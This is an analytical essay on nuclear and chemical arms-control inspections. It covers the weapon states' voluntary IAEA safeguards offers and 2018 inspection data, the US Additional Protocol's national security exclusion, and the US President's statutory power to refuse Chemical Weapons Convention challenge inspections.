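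President Lyndon Johnson replied on 2 December 1967 that the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". He promised that once safeguards applied under the treaty, the IAEA could inspect all nuclear activities in the United States except those with direct national security significance. He specifically included activities in private industry, such as the use of fuel in power stations and its manufacture and reprocessing. Britain made a similar offer the same month.

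The United States had already volunteered four reactors for IAEA safeguards in 1962, as Carlson and colleagues note, but Johnson's offer was far broader. It was fairly easy for a weapon state to make, because the exception kept inspectors away from anything military. It addressed the commercial complaint but not the larger inequality, since the United States would keep its weapons regardless of what inspectors found in its power stations.

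The US agreement took more than a decade. Presidents Nixon and Ford reaffirmed Johnson's offer, the IAEA's Board approved a text in September 1976, and Jimmy Carter sent it to the Senate in February 1978. Carter's *Message to the Senate Transmitting an Agreement on Nuclear Safeguards* (1978) described Johnson's purpose as showing that safeguards "would not work to any nation's commercial disadvantage". The agreement entered into force in 1980, after Britain's (1978) and before those with France (1981), the Soviet Union (1985) and China (1989). France and China opened some facilities to inspectors before they joined the NPT in 1992. According to Arms Control Wonk, the preambles of all five agreements give the same reason for the offer, which is to encourage every state to accept IAEA safeguards.

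### What the five agreements allow

Under the American offer, the government reviews each civilian facility and lists it as eligible for safeguards unless it associates the facility with activities of direct national security significance. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2020), more than 250 NRC-licensed facilities have joined the list since the agreement took effect, and the Department of Energy adds others. The IAEA chooses facilities from the list, and those it selects for inspection undergo much the same checks as Japanese ones. The agency can also ask a facility only for its nuclear material accounts, which four NRC-licensed facilities were sending in 2020.

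The five agreements differ mainly in how much the agency may safeguard. The American and British agreements in principle cover all civilian nuclear material, subject to a national security exception. Arms Control Wonk describes the other three as more restrictive. Under those, each government chooses which of its peaceful facilities to open, so it can leave out a civilian plant without citing national security.

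France's narrower offer matters less because France also belongs to Euratom, the European Union's nuclear body, whose inspectors check all of its civilian nuclear material. The IAEA also checks certain French fuel-cycle plants, according to the *Hiroshima Report 2026*, an annual survey by Japan's Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace. China and Russia have no comparable outside inspectorate. Britain lost Euratom inspections when it left the EU and Euratom, and it signed a replacement agreement with the IAEA in 2018.

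According to Carlson and colleagues, each of the five nuclear-weapon states chooses which facilities to offer, can add or remove nuclear material as it decides, and can withdraw a whole facility from safeguards. No state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement has these freedoms.

With these freedoms, a weapon state hardly needs a right of refusal, because it can keep a site off the list and the IAEA then has no grounds to ask for access. The five states have also accepted Additional Protocols, though those of China and Russia give inspectors no complementary access.

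### What the IAEA inspected in 2018

The IAEA does not publish the number of inspections it carries out in each weapon state. The most detailed public figures come from its report for 2018, an official-use-only document that the website Arms Control Law posted.

| State | Eligible facilities | Selected | Inspections | Person-days | Cost to the IAEA's regular budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 25 | 3 | 7 | 61 | €0.94 million |
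| France | 17 | 3 | 19 | 123 | €1.51 million |
| Russia | 22 | 1 | 1 | 6 | None |
| United Kingdom | 61 | 3 | 39 | 188 | €2.12 million |
| United States | 292 | 1 | 4 | 19 | None |
| All five | 417 | 11 | 70 | 397 | €4.57 million |

Voluntary contributions from member states, outside the regular budget, paid for the inspections in Russia and the United States.

The five states together accounted for 397 person-days, less than a third of Japan's 1,375 and about two fifths of Iran's 989. Safeguards cost the regular budget €18.6 million in Japan, €17.0 million in Iran and €12.4 million in Canada. In China they cost €944,000, slightly less than in Australia, which has no nuclear power stations.

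The United States made by far the largest offer but received very little inspection, while France offered 17 facilities and received six times as many person-days of inspection. The United States chose what to leave off its list and kept the right to withdraw material, but the IAEA decided how much of the rest to inspect.

When the IAEA selects facilities for inspection, it mainly considers whether inspecting a facility would satisfy an obligation the state has under another agreement, whether inspectors would gain experience with new methods or equipment, and whether checking material before export would save work in the country that receives it. These considerations favour plants that handle large amounts of sensitive or exported material. Three enrichment plants accounted for 290 of the 397 person-days of inspection that year, and four storage sites for another 93. A reprocessing plant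 received 12 and a research reactor two. The one power reactor the agency had selected was not inspected.

At the end of 2018, the selected sites held 10,917 significant quantities (about 87 tonnes) of plutonium separated from used fuel, roughly nine tenths of all the separated plutonium under IAEA safeguards worldwide. Separated plutonium is the civilian material closest to use in a bomb, so comparing only the number of facilities, 11 out of 417, understates the agency's coverage.

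The five states held 17% of all nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, measured in significant quantities, and accounted for 6% of the agency's days in the field. Some of this difference is reasonable, because plutonium sealed in storage needs fewer visits than material moving through a working plant. But the 17% excludes material at the 406 facilities the agency did not select, as well as all military stocks. Nobody outside the five governments can tell from these figures what share of the states' civilian plutonium the inspectors see.

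Britain sent the IAEA 380,230 reports of inventory changes in 2018, about 43% of the world total, while France sent 65,274, the United States 38,636, China 1,011 and Russia none. British operators therefore had a substantial accounting burden even though inspectors visited only three of their sites.

The agency also noted in its 2018 report that there had been no withdrawals in France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States, which implies that China had used its right to withdraw some material. The report gives neither the amount nor the purpose.

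Newer figures are patchy but show little change. For 2024, Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace lists ten facilities under safeguards in the five states:

- a power reactor and an enrichment plant in China
- a fuel plant, a reprocessing plant and an enrichment plant in France
- one store in Russia
- an enrichment plant and two stores in the United Kingdom
- one store in the United States

British records show 37 IAEA inspections that year, compared with 39 in 2018. In France, inspectors made ten visits and spent 61 person-days, half the 2018 figure. The person-day figure comes from France's Euratom committee, which may count days differently from the IAEA.

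### Is there anything to detect?

The main defence of these low numbers is that diversion to weapons in a weapon state would not violate the NPT, so inspecting its power stations would only use up days that inspectors need in countries where diversion would be a violation.

According to Arms Control Wonk, the IAEA's policy under Mohamed ElBaradei, Director General until 2009, was to add safeguards in weapon states only if they brought a specific benefit or a member state paid for them. Carlson and colleagues write that when money was short, the IAEA usually cut inspections in the weapon states first.

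Even if the five nuclear-weapon states may build as many weapons as they like, inspectors could still find a violation, because a voluntary-offer agreement lets material leave safeguards only in the ways it provides. In 2024 the IAEA looked for undeclared withdrawals there and found no sign of any. This is a weak test, because a government that can withdraw material openly has little reason to do it in secret. If inspectors did catch a secret withdrawal, the offence would be a failure to give notice.

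Inspectors in a nuclear-weapon state have more to look for when the state has made commitments to other countries about its nuclear material. Russia supplied China with two enrichment plants, and the IAEA safeguards one of them because Russia required it in the supply agreement. Some foreign customers who sent used fuel to France and Britain for reprocessing had contracts that required IAEA safeguards on the plutonium. The NPT allows these governments to have nuclear weapons, but using such material in them would break a commitment to a supplier or customer, and the inspections are there to detect that diversion.

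India, a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT, accepted safeguards on its civilian facilities to gain access to foreign nuclear fuel and technology. In 2018 the IAEA spent 268 person-days at Indian sites, more than in China, France, Russia and the United States together. The agency checks whether the safeguarded material and facilities serve any military purpose, even though India has other plants that can supply its weapons. If this is worth checking in India, it is hard to see why it would be pointless in China. A defender of the present system could reply that the checks in India exist to reassure its suppliers, and that most civilian material in the five weapon states comes with no such condition.

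The defence of limited inspections is strongest when the question is whether to add one more. Suppose the IAEA added a twelfth facility to the 11 it had selected in 2018. A government that wanted civilian plutonium or uranium for weapons could simply take it from one of the other 405. Arms Control Wonk calls the benefit of safeguarding one more activity in a weapon state "minimal or even zero" in most cases. If inspectors covered every civilian site, each inspection would be worth more, because the government could no longer move civilian material into weapons without the agency noticing. An extra inspection is therefore worth little partly because there are so few. Full civilian coverage would still exclude military plants, so it could not limit the number of weapons unless these states also agreed to stop producing material for them.

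In the 1990s the IAEA calculated that safeguards on all civilian nuclear activities in the five nuclear-weapon states would cost more than twice its annual safeguards budget. Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States estimated in 1996 that safeguarding all nuclear material at about 875 locations in the five states, India, Israel and Pakistan would take 35,000 person-days of inspection a year. The agency was then carrying out about 8,200.

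The 2018 data also suggest that budget worries are justified for any plan to inspect every eligible facility in the weapon states. That year the IAEA spent 511.5 days in the field on India's 13 facilities, including travel and rest, or about 39 days each. At that rate, the weapon states' 417 eligible facilities would have needed about 16,400 days, more than the roughly 13,600 the agency spent worldwide. The calculation is crude, because most of India's safeguarded facilities are power reactors and the weapon states' lists are more mixed.

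Governments decide the size of the budget, though. In June 2013 the Board failed to approve a budget for the following year. Arms Control Wonk reports that most advanced countries did not want a large increase, and neither did the developing countries with little to safeguard. The weapon states could pay for more inspections on their own territory, as voluntary contributions already do for Russia and the United States. The United States can clearly afford to. In 2018 it provided €20.4 million of the €29.9 million that members allotted to safeguards outside the regular budget, more than four times what the regular budget spent on all five weapon states.

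This solution has two problems. If an inspectorate depends on voluntary money from a state it inspects, other members may doubt its findings, and one governor warned in 2013 that such funding challenged the agency's "impartiality and independence". The money can also stop when the donor loses interest. Arms Control Wonk raises the idea of dividing safeguards costs among states according to the verification burden in each, which would make the income more dependable. But under present practice, Japan and Iran would get the largest bills and the weapon states very small ones, which would add to the inequality.

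### Fairness to competitors and practice for disarmament

Even if inspections in weapon states detected nothing, they could still share the burden of safeguards among competing industries, which was the purpose Johnson announced. They have done little to share it. By the end of 2020 the IAEA had inspected twelve NRC-licensed facilities in forty years. A Japanese fuel company has to plan its stocktaking around inspectors, while an American competitor can expect never to be inspected by the IAEA. The NRC still says the agreement shows other countries that safeguards will not put their facilities at an economic disadvantage. Inspecting twelve facilities can show that the United States is willing to accept inspectors, but it doesn't come close to equalising the costs.

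The disadvantage may never have been large. Japan and West Germany built big nuclear industries under full safeguards, so the burden can't have been crippling. Inspecting more American plants would help a Japanese operator only by imposing the same inconvenience on a competitor. That is a waste if only total costs matter, but someone who cares about equal treatment may still want it, because a government that has to follow a rule has more reason to keep it reasonable. According to Carlson and colleagues, one of the original purposes of the offers was to let weapon states appreciate, at least to a limited extent, the burdens that inspections created elsewhere.

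Checks before export address the commercial complaint better, because they can reduce the inspection burden on other countries. If the IAEA verifies enriched uranium at a French or British plant before it is shipped, the agency can do somewhat less verification in the non-nuclear-weapon state that buys it. The large share of inspection at enrichment plants may therefore be the most useful part of the system for states under comprehensive safeguards, even though its purpose has little to do with checking France or Britain.

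The offers also give inspectors practice. The IAEA can test methods and equipment at large plants of types that few non-nuclear-weapon states have, which was another original purpose of the offers, according to Carlson and colleagues. This practice would matter most if the weapon states ever disarmed. The members of the NPT agreed at their 2010 review conference that comprehensive safeguards should apply to every state once nuclear weapons are gone. Inspectors would then have to check whether a former weapon state had declared all its material, and long, verified records would make that much easier. They would have better records to start from in Britain, which already sends hundreds of thousands of reports a year, than in Russia, which sent no reports of inventory changes in 2018. But the practice covers only civilian sites, and the hardest questions would be about what the military plants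 had produced.

Non-nuclear-weapon states continue to ask the five to accept more safeguards. The 2010 conference called for wider safeguards at the weapon states' peaceful facilities, though "in the most economic and practical way possible" and within the IAEA's resources. In 2013 a member of the agency's Board urged the five to expand their offers, particularly at enrichment and reprocessing plants. In 2025 the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, went further and called on them to accept comprehensive safeguards. Russia, by contrast, has worried that changes in the safeguards system could extend the IAEA's authority in states without comprehensive agreements, including Russia.

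A larger offer might not win much goodwill. Arms Control Wonk argues that most non-nuclear-weapon states care far more about disarmament than about unequal inspections, and that wider safeguards would probably not persuade countries holding back on the test ban or on a ban on producing fissile material. This is a good reason not to expect a diplomatic breakthrough from inspecting American power stations, but a weaker objection to the 2013 request, which concerned the few kinds of plant that can produce material for a bomb. The British government says that all its enrichment and reprocessing has been under safeguards since 1998, so at least one weapon state has found this workable.

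## The national security exclusion in the United States Additional Protocol

The Additional Protocol lets the IAEA ask about nuclear work that a government has not opened to inspection, so a nuclear-weapon state that accepts it may want a way to refuse inspectors access. The United States accepted nearly the same text as Japan or Germany, but added a clause that lets it keep inspectors away from anything with direct national security significance. The other four nuclear-weapon states offered to accept only parts of the text.

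### Two added paragraphs

The American Protocol has two provisions that the model lacks, according to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004). The NRC's *Additional Protocol to the U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* quotes both in full. Article 1.b, the national security exclusion, commits the United States to apply the Protocol, "excluding only instances" in which inspectors would gain access to activities that bear directly on national security, or to locations and information connected with those activities. Article 1.c lets the United States use managed access for the same activities, locations and information.

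Every state with an Additional Protocol may ask for managed access, but the Model Additional Protocol allows it only to protect information that would help others build weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to guard commercial secrets. Hirsch (2004) points out in *The IAEA Additional Protocol* that these arrangements must not stop the IAEA from getting credible assurance that a place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Article 1.c of the US protocol adds national security to the permitted grounds and contains no such condition.

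The State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), an article-by-article analysis for the Senate, explains how the government meant to use the exclusion. The United States limits much of the IAEA's access in advance by declaring only unclassified activities to which it has already decided it can give enough access, since most of the agency's access rights extend only to declared places. The agency may also ask to take samples at an undeclared place, but the United States will refuse if the visit would reach national security activities. Even where it admits inspectors, it may forbid a particular measure.

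The United States has "sole discretion" over whether the exclusion applies. In practice, the department whose activities are at stake decides, so the Department of Energy would judge a request to enter one of its own laboratories. The IAEA cannot appeal. The Board of Governors could find Japan in non-compliance if it turned inspectors away without grounds, but the United States has a treaty right to refuse access under Article 1.b, so the Board would have little to judge.

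The State Department acknowledged that the United States would keep some nuclear material and activities outside both of its agreements with the IAEA, including some at locations that belong to the civilian nuclear programme, and said that the agency "knows and accepts" this. The government also told the IAEA that it expected the agency to seek access in the United States only to improve its work in non-nuclear-weapon states, and always to let Washington answer a question in writing before asking for a visit to resolve it. The Model Additional Protocol normally gives states that chance too, but it lets the IAEA go ahead without it if delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

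### Ten years from signature to entry into force

The Protocol began as a response to the same commercial complaint that led to President Johnson's 1967 offer. During negotiations in 1996 and 1997, Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain resisted American efforts to strengthen the draft because the measures would not apply to the United States. According to Hirsch, President Clinton broke the deadlock by promising to apply the new measures as fully as American obligations under the NPT allowed.

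The IAEA's Board approved the American text on 11 June 1998, and the United States and the agency signed it the next day. President George W. Bush did not send it to the Senate until May 2002. The Defense Department worried about how much the IAEA would be able to see, which delayed the government's draft of the necessary legislation until November 2003. In February 2004 Richard Lugar, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, complained that some officials were still trying to stall a treaty the president supported, according to the Arms Control Association's *Lugar Says Some Administration Officials Undermining Bush's Efforts on Additional Protocol*.

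The Senate consented to ratification on 31 March 2004, the day of Lugar's floor statement, which the Acronym Institute published under the heading *US Senate ratifies the Additional Protocol* (2004). The Senate attached two conditions and eight understandings. Before ratifying, the President had to certify that regulations on the use of the exclusion would be in force within 180 days.

The legislation took even longer, passing in December 2006 as the second title of a law on nuclear cooperation with India. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-India Nuclear Cooperation* describes this history. In February 2008 an executive order directed the departments to write their rules, and the Protocol entered into force on 6 January 2009.

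### The 2006 act

Congress opened the act with findings, now codified in Title 22 of the U.S. Code. One describes American participation as "completely voluntary". Another commits the United States not to declare anything of direct national security significance or allow inspection of it.

The act's operative sections are stricter than the treaty, whose Articles 1.b and 1.c let the government either exclude inspectors or admit them under managed access. The act bars declaring or inspecting any current or former Defense or Energy Department site that has direct national security significance. Inspectors can enter a civilian building inside a weapons laboratory only if officials treat it as separate from the rest, so access depends heavily on where officials draw the boundary.

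The act is strictest on environmental sampling for traces of nuclear work. Sampling at a particular location, such as a wipe of a laboratory bench, is forbidden unless the President has made three findings and reported them to the relevant committees of Congress:

- The sample is necessary to improve the IAEA's ability to detect undeclared nuclear activities in a non-nuclear-weapon state.
- The sample will not give the IAEA access to locations, activities or information of direct national security significance.
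- The United States has had enough opportunity to consult the agency, or has itself asked for the sampling.

The same test applies to wide-area sampling, which collects air, water, soil or similar samples at many points to look for nuclear activity across a region. The IAEA's Board had not approved procedures for it when the Protocol went to the Senate, and the State Department saw no reason the IAEA would ever need it in the United States.

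Congress also specified that a sample is not "necessary" just because it would set a good example of cooperation or build political support for sampling elsewhere. This is odd, because setting an example was a main reason officials gave for joining the Protocol.

The first condition also applies to sites with no secrets to protect. An American fuel plant with no military connection would still be closed to sampling unless the sample helped the IAEA find something in another country. The U.S. Code presents this as an application of Article 1.b, although Article 1.b excludes "only" cases in which inspectors would reach national security activities. The second condition already covers the risk that a swipe might pick up traces of secret work.

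Other sections of the American act control inspection visits. The model protocol lets a state send officials with inspectors, provided the officials do not delay them, but the act requires government personnel to accompany inspectors at all times. Nationals of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism may not enter the country to inspect. The President must assess, at least every five years, the vulnerability of every site open to the IAEA, including the risk of espionage.

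The President must send Congress the list of sites for review at least 60 days before the declaration goes to the IAEA, give a reason for each site, and certify that every agency with a national security interest in a site has examined it. The same requirements apply whenever the government adds or removes a site.

### One swipe sample in two countries

Suppose a laboratory has one building where scientists develop ways of recovering plutonium from civilian reactor fuel and another where they work on nuclear weapons. The IAEA finds a published paper from the civilian building that does not match the government's declaration, and asks to take swipe samples there.

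The United States might leave a building at one of its laboratories off its declaration, because the Energy Department may treat the whole laboratory as a site of direct national security significance. The IAEA could still ask to take a sample there as an undeclared location, but the United States would refuse.

If the Energy Department had instead declared the civilian building, the IAEA would have to write to the government at least 24 hours before a visit, giving its reasons and planned activities, and Washington would expect to explain the discrepancy first. If the explanation failed, the Energy Department would handle the request, because the agency associated with a site is responsible for visits to it, according to the NRC's *Additional Protocol*, a page of answers for American companies. The U.S. Code would also require the government to give the operator written notice.

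The swipe would then need the President's findings. The IAEA wants the sample because it doubts an American declaration, so it is hard to see how the President could find the sample necessary for detecting activities in another country. If the laboratory is or was part of the weapons production complex, the United States would use the exclusion to prevent the sampling, as the State Department told the Senate. Inspectors could expect at most a tour of the civilian building, where officials would accompany them throughout, cover sensitive equipment and log off the computers. The tour would only partly answer the agency's question.

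In Japan, the second building could not house nuclear weapons work, but it could house secret research on conventional missiles. If the two buildings shared a nuclear site, Japan would already have had to describe both and supply a map. The IAEA could choose any building on the site to check for undeclared nuclear material, even without a suspicious paper.

Japan could cover the missile parts and negotiate the inspectors' route, because the Model Additional Protocol lets it protect commercial secrets and information useful for building nuclear weapons. The protocol does not list military secrecy as a ground for managed access, though, and Japan's arrangements would have to give the IAEA credible assurance. A request for a swipe sample would be ordinary, since the IAEA reports that inspectors took 150 during complementary access in 31 states in 2018.

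Japan would have more leeway if the IAEA asked to take samples at an undeclared place outside any nuclear site. It could answer that it was unable to provide access, but it would then have to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency without delay, at a neighbouring location or by other means. The American Protocol contains the same duty, but the national security exclusion overrides it.

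### How the five Protocols compare

The Model Additional Protocol requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept all of its measures but lets each nuclear-weapon state choose which to accept. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) describes the negotiations that led to this difference. Egypt wanted the Protocol to apply to all states. The five nuclear-weapon states agreed among themselves on a weaker formula, under which each would accept the measures it judged useful for non-proliferation and compatible with its NPT duty not to help others acquire nuclear weapons. Australia asked that they at least consult the IAEA before choosing, but China and Russia objected and the committee's chairman dropped the phrase.

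The weapon states announced their offers to the Board in May 1997, the day it approved the Model Additional Protocol. The table compares those offers with what the IAEA recorded in 2018.

| State | Measures offered in 1997 | Complementary access offered | Declarations received in 2018 | Complementary access in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | All, except where national security is involved | Yes | 27 | 0 |
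| France | Those concerning activities that involve non-nuclear-weapon states | Yes | 17 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | Those concerning activities that involve non-nuclear-weapon states | Yes | 12 | 0 |
| Russia | Those concerning activities that involve non-nuclear-weapon states | No | 10 | 0 |
| China | Those concerning activities that involve non-nuclear-weapon states | No | 11 | 0 |

On paper the American offer was by far the widest, because it covered everything and only reserved the right to make exclusions under Article 1.b. China and Russia did not need such an exclusion because they offered no complementary access. France and Britain offered access, but tied their commitments to dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states, so their purely domestic activities were not covered.

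The IAEA carried out complementary access 183 times in 51 states in 2018. France received two of these visits, and the other four nuclear-weapon states, including the United States, received none. Iran received 41, more than a fifth of the total, and Japan received 24. Malawi, which had no nuclear facilities under safeguards, received one.

A count of zero complementary access visits doesn't show that the United States refused any. The IAEA uses these visits chiefly to look for undeclared nuclear material, and the United States has told the agency that it has some, so finding it there would mean little. The number of declarations is also a poor guide to the burden, since Bahrain, which has no nuclear facilities, sent 128.

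### The claim of equal inspections

Congress found that the Protocol would open American civilian activities to the "same IAEA inspections" that non-nuclear-weapon states undergo. The NRC similarly claims that American industry accepts the same burdens as its competitors abroad.

Under the Additional Protocol, American companies that mine uranium, make enrichment equipment or do certain kinds of nuclear research must report quarterly or annually to the government, which passes the information to the IAEA. Many of them handle no nuclear material and had no such duties under the 1980 safeguards agreement. They must also admit inspectors if the IAEA asks, and the executive order allows the Commerce Department to obtain a warrant for access to places it regulates.

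The claim is wrong as a description of inspections. The IAEA carried out no complementary access at American facilities in 2018, and by law it cannot take the swipe samples it takes elsewhere unless the President approves them. Inspections under the older agreement were also unequal. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations reported in 2004 that every one since 1993 had taken place at the United States' own request, to safeguard material it no longer needed for defence.

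Critics can also object to the exclusion in principle. The IAEA's member states created the Additional Protocol so that inspectors could find what a government had left out of its declarations, and the exclusion gives the American government a right to leave things out. The IAEA can't tell whether officials omitted a civilian plant for a sound military reason or because a visit would be awkward. Mark Esper, then a Defense Department official, meant to reassure senators in January 2004 when he told them that the United States could "deny access to IAEA inspectors anytime, anyplace", but critics can object to that same power.

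American defenders of the exclusion accept most of this criticism but argue that it doesn't matter. They rely on the usual defence of light inspections in weapon states, and the Senate committee saw "little" for the IAEA to discover in the United States. Some exclusion may even be required, because IAEA inspectors come from many countries and the NPT forbids a nuclear-weapon state to help others acquire the bomb. On this view, the Protocol is valuable for its effect on other countries. Susan Burk of the State Department testified that inspections in the United States served a "political purpose" by showing support for the non-proliferation system. The State Department also expected them to help the IAEA develop techniques to use elsewhere.

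There is decent evidence that the American promise had a political effect. Rosenthal and colleagues, who worked from the negotiating record, conclude that the Board could not have reached consensus on the model protocol without the five weapon states' commitments. The evidence that ratification mattered is much weaker. By March 2004, nearly five years before the United States brought its own protocol into force, 81 states had signed Additional Protocols and 39 had brought them into force. Some later governments may have been waiting for Washington, but most of the benefit seems to have come from Clinton's pledge and the 1998 signature.

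The promise that inspectors would gain practice is even weaker. They gain none without visits, and the 2006 act discourages sampling, the technique they would most want to try on large, complicated plants.

The reply therefore justifies keeping inspectors out of weapons sites, but not everything the exclusion covers. The United States could have accepted swipe sampling at purely civilian plants without exposing secrets. It could also have promised, whenever it invoked the exclusion at a civilian location, to try to answer the IAEA's question some other way, as Japan must when it cannot provide access. Officials might respond that even a partial answer can reveal what they are hiding, which is a reasonable concern at a weapons laboratory but a weak one at a commercial fuel plant.

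Even the strongest American defence of the exclusion depends on the United States having made a different promise from Japan's. The President's power to refuse chemical weapons inspectors cannot be defended this way.

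## Challenge inspections for chemical weapons and the US President's power to refuse them

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) sets the same duties and checks for every party. Routine inspections cover sites that a state has declared. A party that suspects another can ask the OPCW to carry out a short-notice challenge inspection anywhere else. A state hiding nerve agent would be unlikely to declare the site, so routine inspections alone would leave the same gap that Iraq exposed in nuclear safeguards.

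Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, requires each party to permit challenge inspections. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, on the US government's website about the treaty, calls this duty "unconditional" and says that a party has "no right of refusal", unlike under the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty, which limited tanks and other heavy weapons. In 1998 the US Congress nonetheless gave the President the power to refuse a challenge inspection.

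### From the request to the report

A government that suspects a violation can first ask the other state for an explanation, due within ten days, but does not have to. It sends its inspection request to the OPCW's Director-General and Executive Council. The request names the state, the point of entry, the size and type of the site and the suspected violation, and gives "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. In the American interpretation, that information does not include sensitive intelligence.

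The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which it may do only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Stopping it takes three quarters of all 41 members, or 31 votes. No state has a veto, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, nine of the other 39 members can prevent a halt by voting against it or abstaining.

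This procedure was a compromise. Some developing countries feared abuse and wanted the Council to decide whether each inspection should go ahead, while the United States and others wanted inspections to be automatic. According to the US government's analysis, the short deadline and the high majority could make an inspection difficult to stop.

The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. Because the accuser can withhold the exact location until shortly before then, the notice may come days after the request. But a state on the Executive Council learns of the request immediately. The convention reserves some Council seats for states with large chemical industries, so a great power is more likely than a small state to have this extra warning.

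Part X of the convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the later deadlines, most of them counted from the inspection team's arrival at the point of entry. The table shows the slowest timetable the convention allows for an undeclared site.

| Latest time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The Director-General gives the state the request and the site's location |
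| Hour 0 | The inspectors arrive and present their mandate |
| Hour 12 | The state starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| Hour 24 | The state accepts the perimeter the accuser drew or proposes another |
| Hour 36 | The state brings the inspectors to the perimeter |
| Hour 108 | The inspectors enter the site |
| Hour 192 | The inspection ends, after up to 84 hours, unless the state agrees to extend it |

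A state can therefore take five days between first notice and first entry. Most of that time goes to arguing over the perimeter. The state may propose a different line, but it must enclose the whole area the accuser requested, so the state can keep inspectors farther away but cannot shrink the site. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours, the state's line becomes final. Access is generally much faster at sites the state has already declared, where inspectors reach the perimeter by hour 24.

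While they wait, the inspectors can log and photograph departing vehicles and take air, soil and wipe samples in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. They may also inspect these vehicles, but not people or their private cars. A cheater could probably drive out with documents or a small flask, but not production equipment.

The team sends a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base. The inspected state sees a draft of the final report within 20 days and can ask the OPCW to remove confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The final report is due within 30 days of the inspection and goes to every party. It must cover what the inspectors found and how far the state cooperated, so a state cannot hide obstruction from the other parties.

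The Executive Council reviews the report and considers whether either side broke the rules. An accuser that abused its right to request an inspection may have to pay part of the cost. According to the US government's analysis, the Council may address governments' concerns but does not decide whether a violation occurred. Some developing countries wanted an international body to make that decision, while the United States and others wanted each government to judge for itself.

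### Secrets the inspected state may keep

Under the rules of managed access, the inspected state negotiates with the inspectors over how much they will see inside the perimeter. It must allow "the greatest degree of access", though it may take account of constitutional limits on searches and take the measures necessary to protect national security. It may not use either ground to hide a violation. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way.

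If a party accused the United States of keeping nerve agent in a hangar that also houses a secret aircraft, American officials could cover the aircraft, log off the computers and admit only one inspector to the most sensitive area. They could limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the convention's lists and their breakdown products. If they would not open a container, they might lift part of its cover. The inspectors would still learn a fair amount about whether the hangar had held nerve agent, while learning little about the aircraft.

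The convention already protects military secrets, but it does not let officials keep inspectors off the base. The American nuclear protocol, by contrast, includes a national security exclusion that the IAEA accepted.

### The American act of 1998

The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* put the convention into US law. Under section 307, now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, the President "may deny a request to inspect any facility" in the United States after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests" of the country. A refusal must be consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons.

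The President can refuse routine inspections as well as challenge inspections, and a possible threat to national security is enough. Managed access would remove most threats, but the section of the act that grants this power does not require the President to try it first or to offer the inspectors an alternative. The preceding section makes it unlawful for anyone else to wilfully refuse an inspection that the act authorises.

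Section 304(f)(1) forbids the transfer of any sample collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad. Inspectors can analyse samples on site with their own equipment, but when they need outside analysis, the convention provides for at least two OPCW-approved laboratories. For American samples, all of them would have to be in the United States. American chemists might well report honestly, but other governments would have to trust laboratories in the country under suspicion, which an international inspectorate is supposed to make unnecessary.

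Section 305 lets the owner of a site withhold consent "for any reason or no reason". To carry out a challenge inspection, the government must then obtain a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken or is breaking the act. This restriction is easier to justify than section 307, because the convention expressly allows for constitutional limits on searches.

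The warrant requirement could still block a justified inspection. The accusing state has to explain its concern but may withhold sensitive intelligence, whereas an American judge needs evidence to issue a warrant. An accusation that relies on an undisclosed spy could therefore satisfy the OPCW but fail in court. At a military base, the government can consent to an inspection without a warrant, so the President's power to refuse matters most there.

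Some smaller provisions reflect Congress's worries about inspections. An FBI agent must accompany every team, while staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not, presumably to keep the visit from becoming a search for other offences. If a court holds the United States liable for an inspector's misconduct, the inspector faces at least ten years of American sanctions. The President must report to Congress annually on any possible industrial espionage by inspectors.

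These worries had dominated the Senate's debate on ratification. Opponents led by Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, argued that foreign inspectors would steal trade secrets and search private property in breach of the Constitution. Supporters accepted 28 conditions, and in April 1997 the Senate approved the treaty by 74 to 26. Two conditions required the President to certify that no samples would go to foreign laboratories and that officials would get criminal warrants for challenge inspections when owners refused consent. Congress wrote both into law in the 1998 act.

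The Congressional Record, *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997*, shows that the power to refuse was already in the bill the Senate took up on 23 May 1997, a month after the ratification vote. Congress then tied the bill to sanctions on foreign suppliers of Iran's missile programme, and President Clinton vetoed the package. The act passed in October 1998 as part of a large spending law. It let the President refuse inspections in the United States, although the US had pressed other governments to accept automatic inspections.

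### Does an unused power break the treaty?

If a President used section 307 to block a challenge inspection, the United States would violate Article IX. Section 307 would not excuse the violation, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) bars a state from invoking its domestic law to justify failing to perform a treaty. The United States has not ratified the Vienna Convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

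The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges inspectors to respect the laws of the state they visit, but this rule governs how inspectors behave and does not let a state refuse an inspection. If it also covered laws against inspection, any party could escape its duty under Article IX by passing one. The convention's allowance for constitutional limits does not cover section 307, which is an ordinary statute unrelated to searches or property rights.

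It is less clear whether the section breaches the convention while nobody uses it. The UN's International Law Commission declined to set a general rule in its 2001 commentary on state responsibility. Passing an incompatible law can breach some obligations immediately, and others only when the state applies the law.

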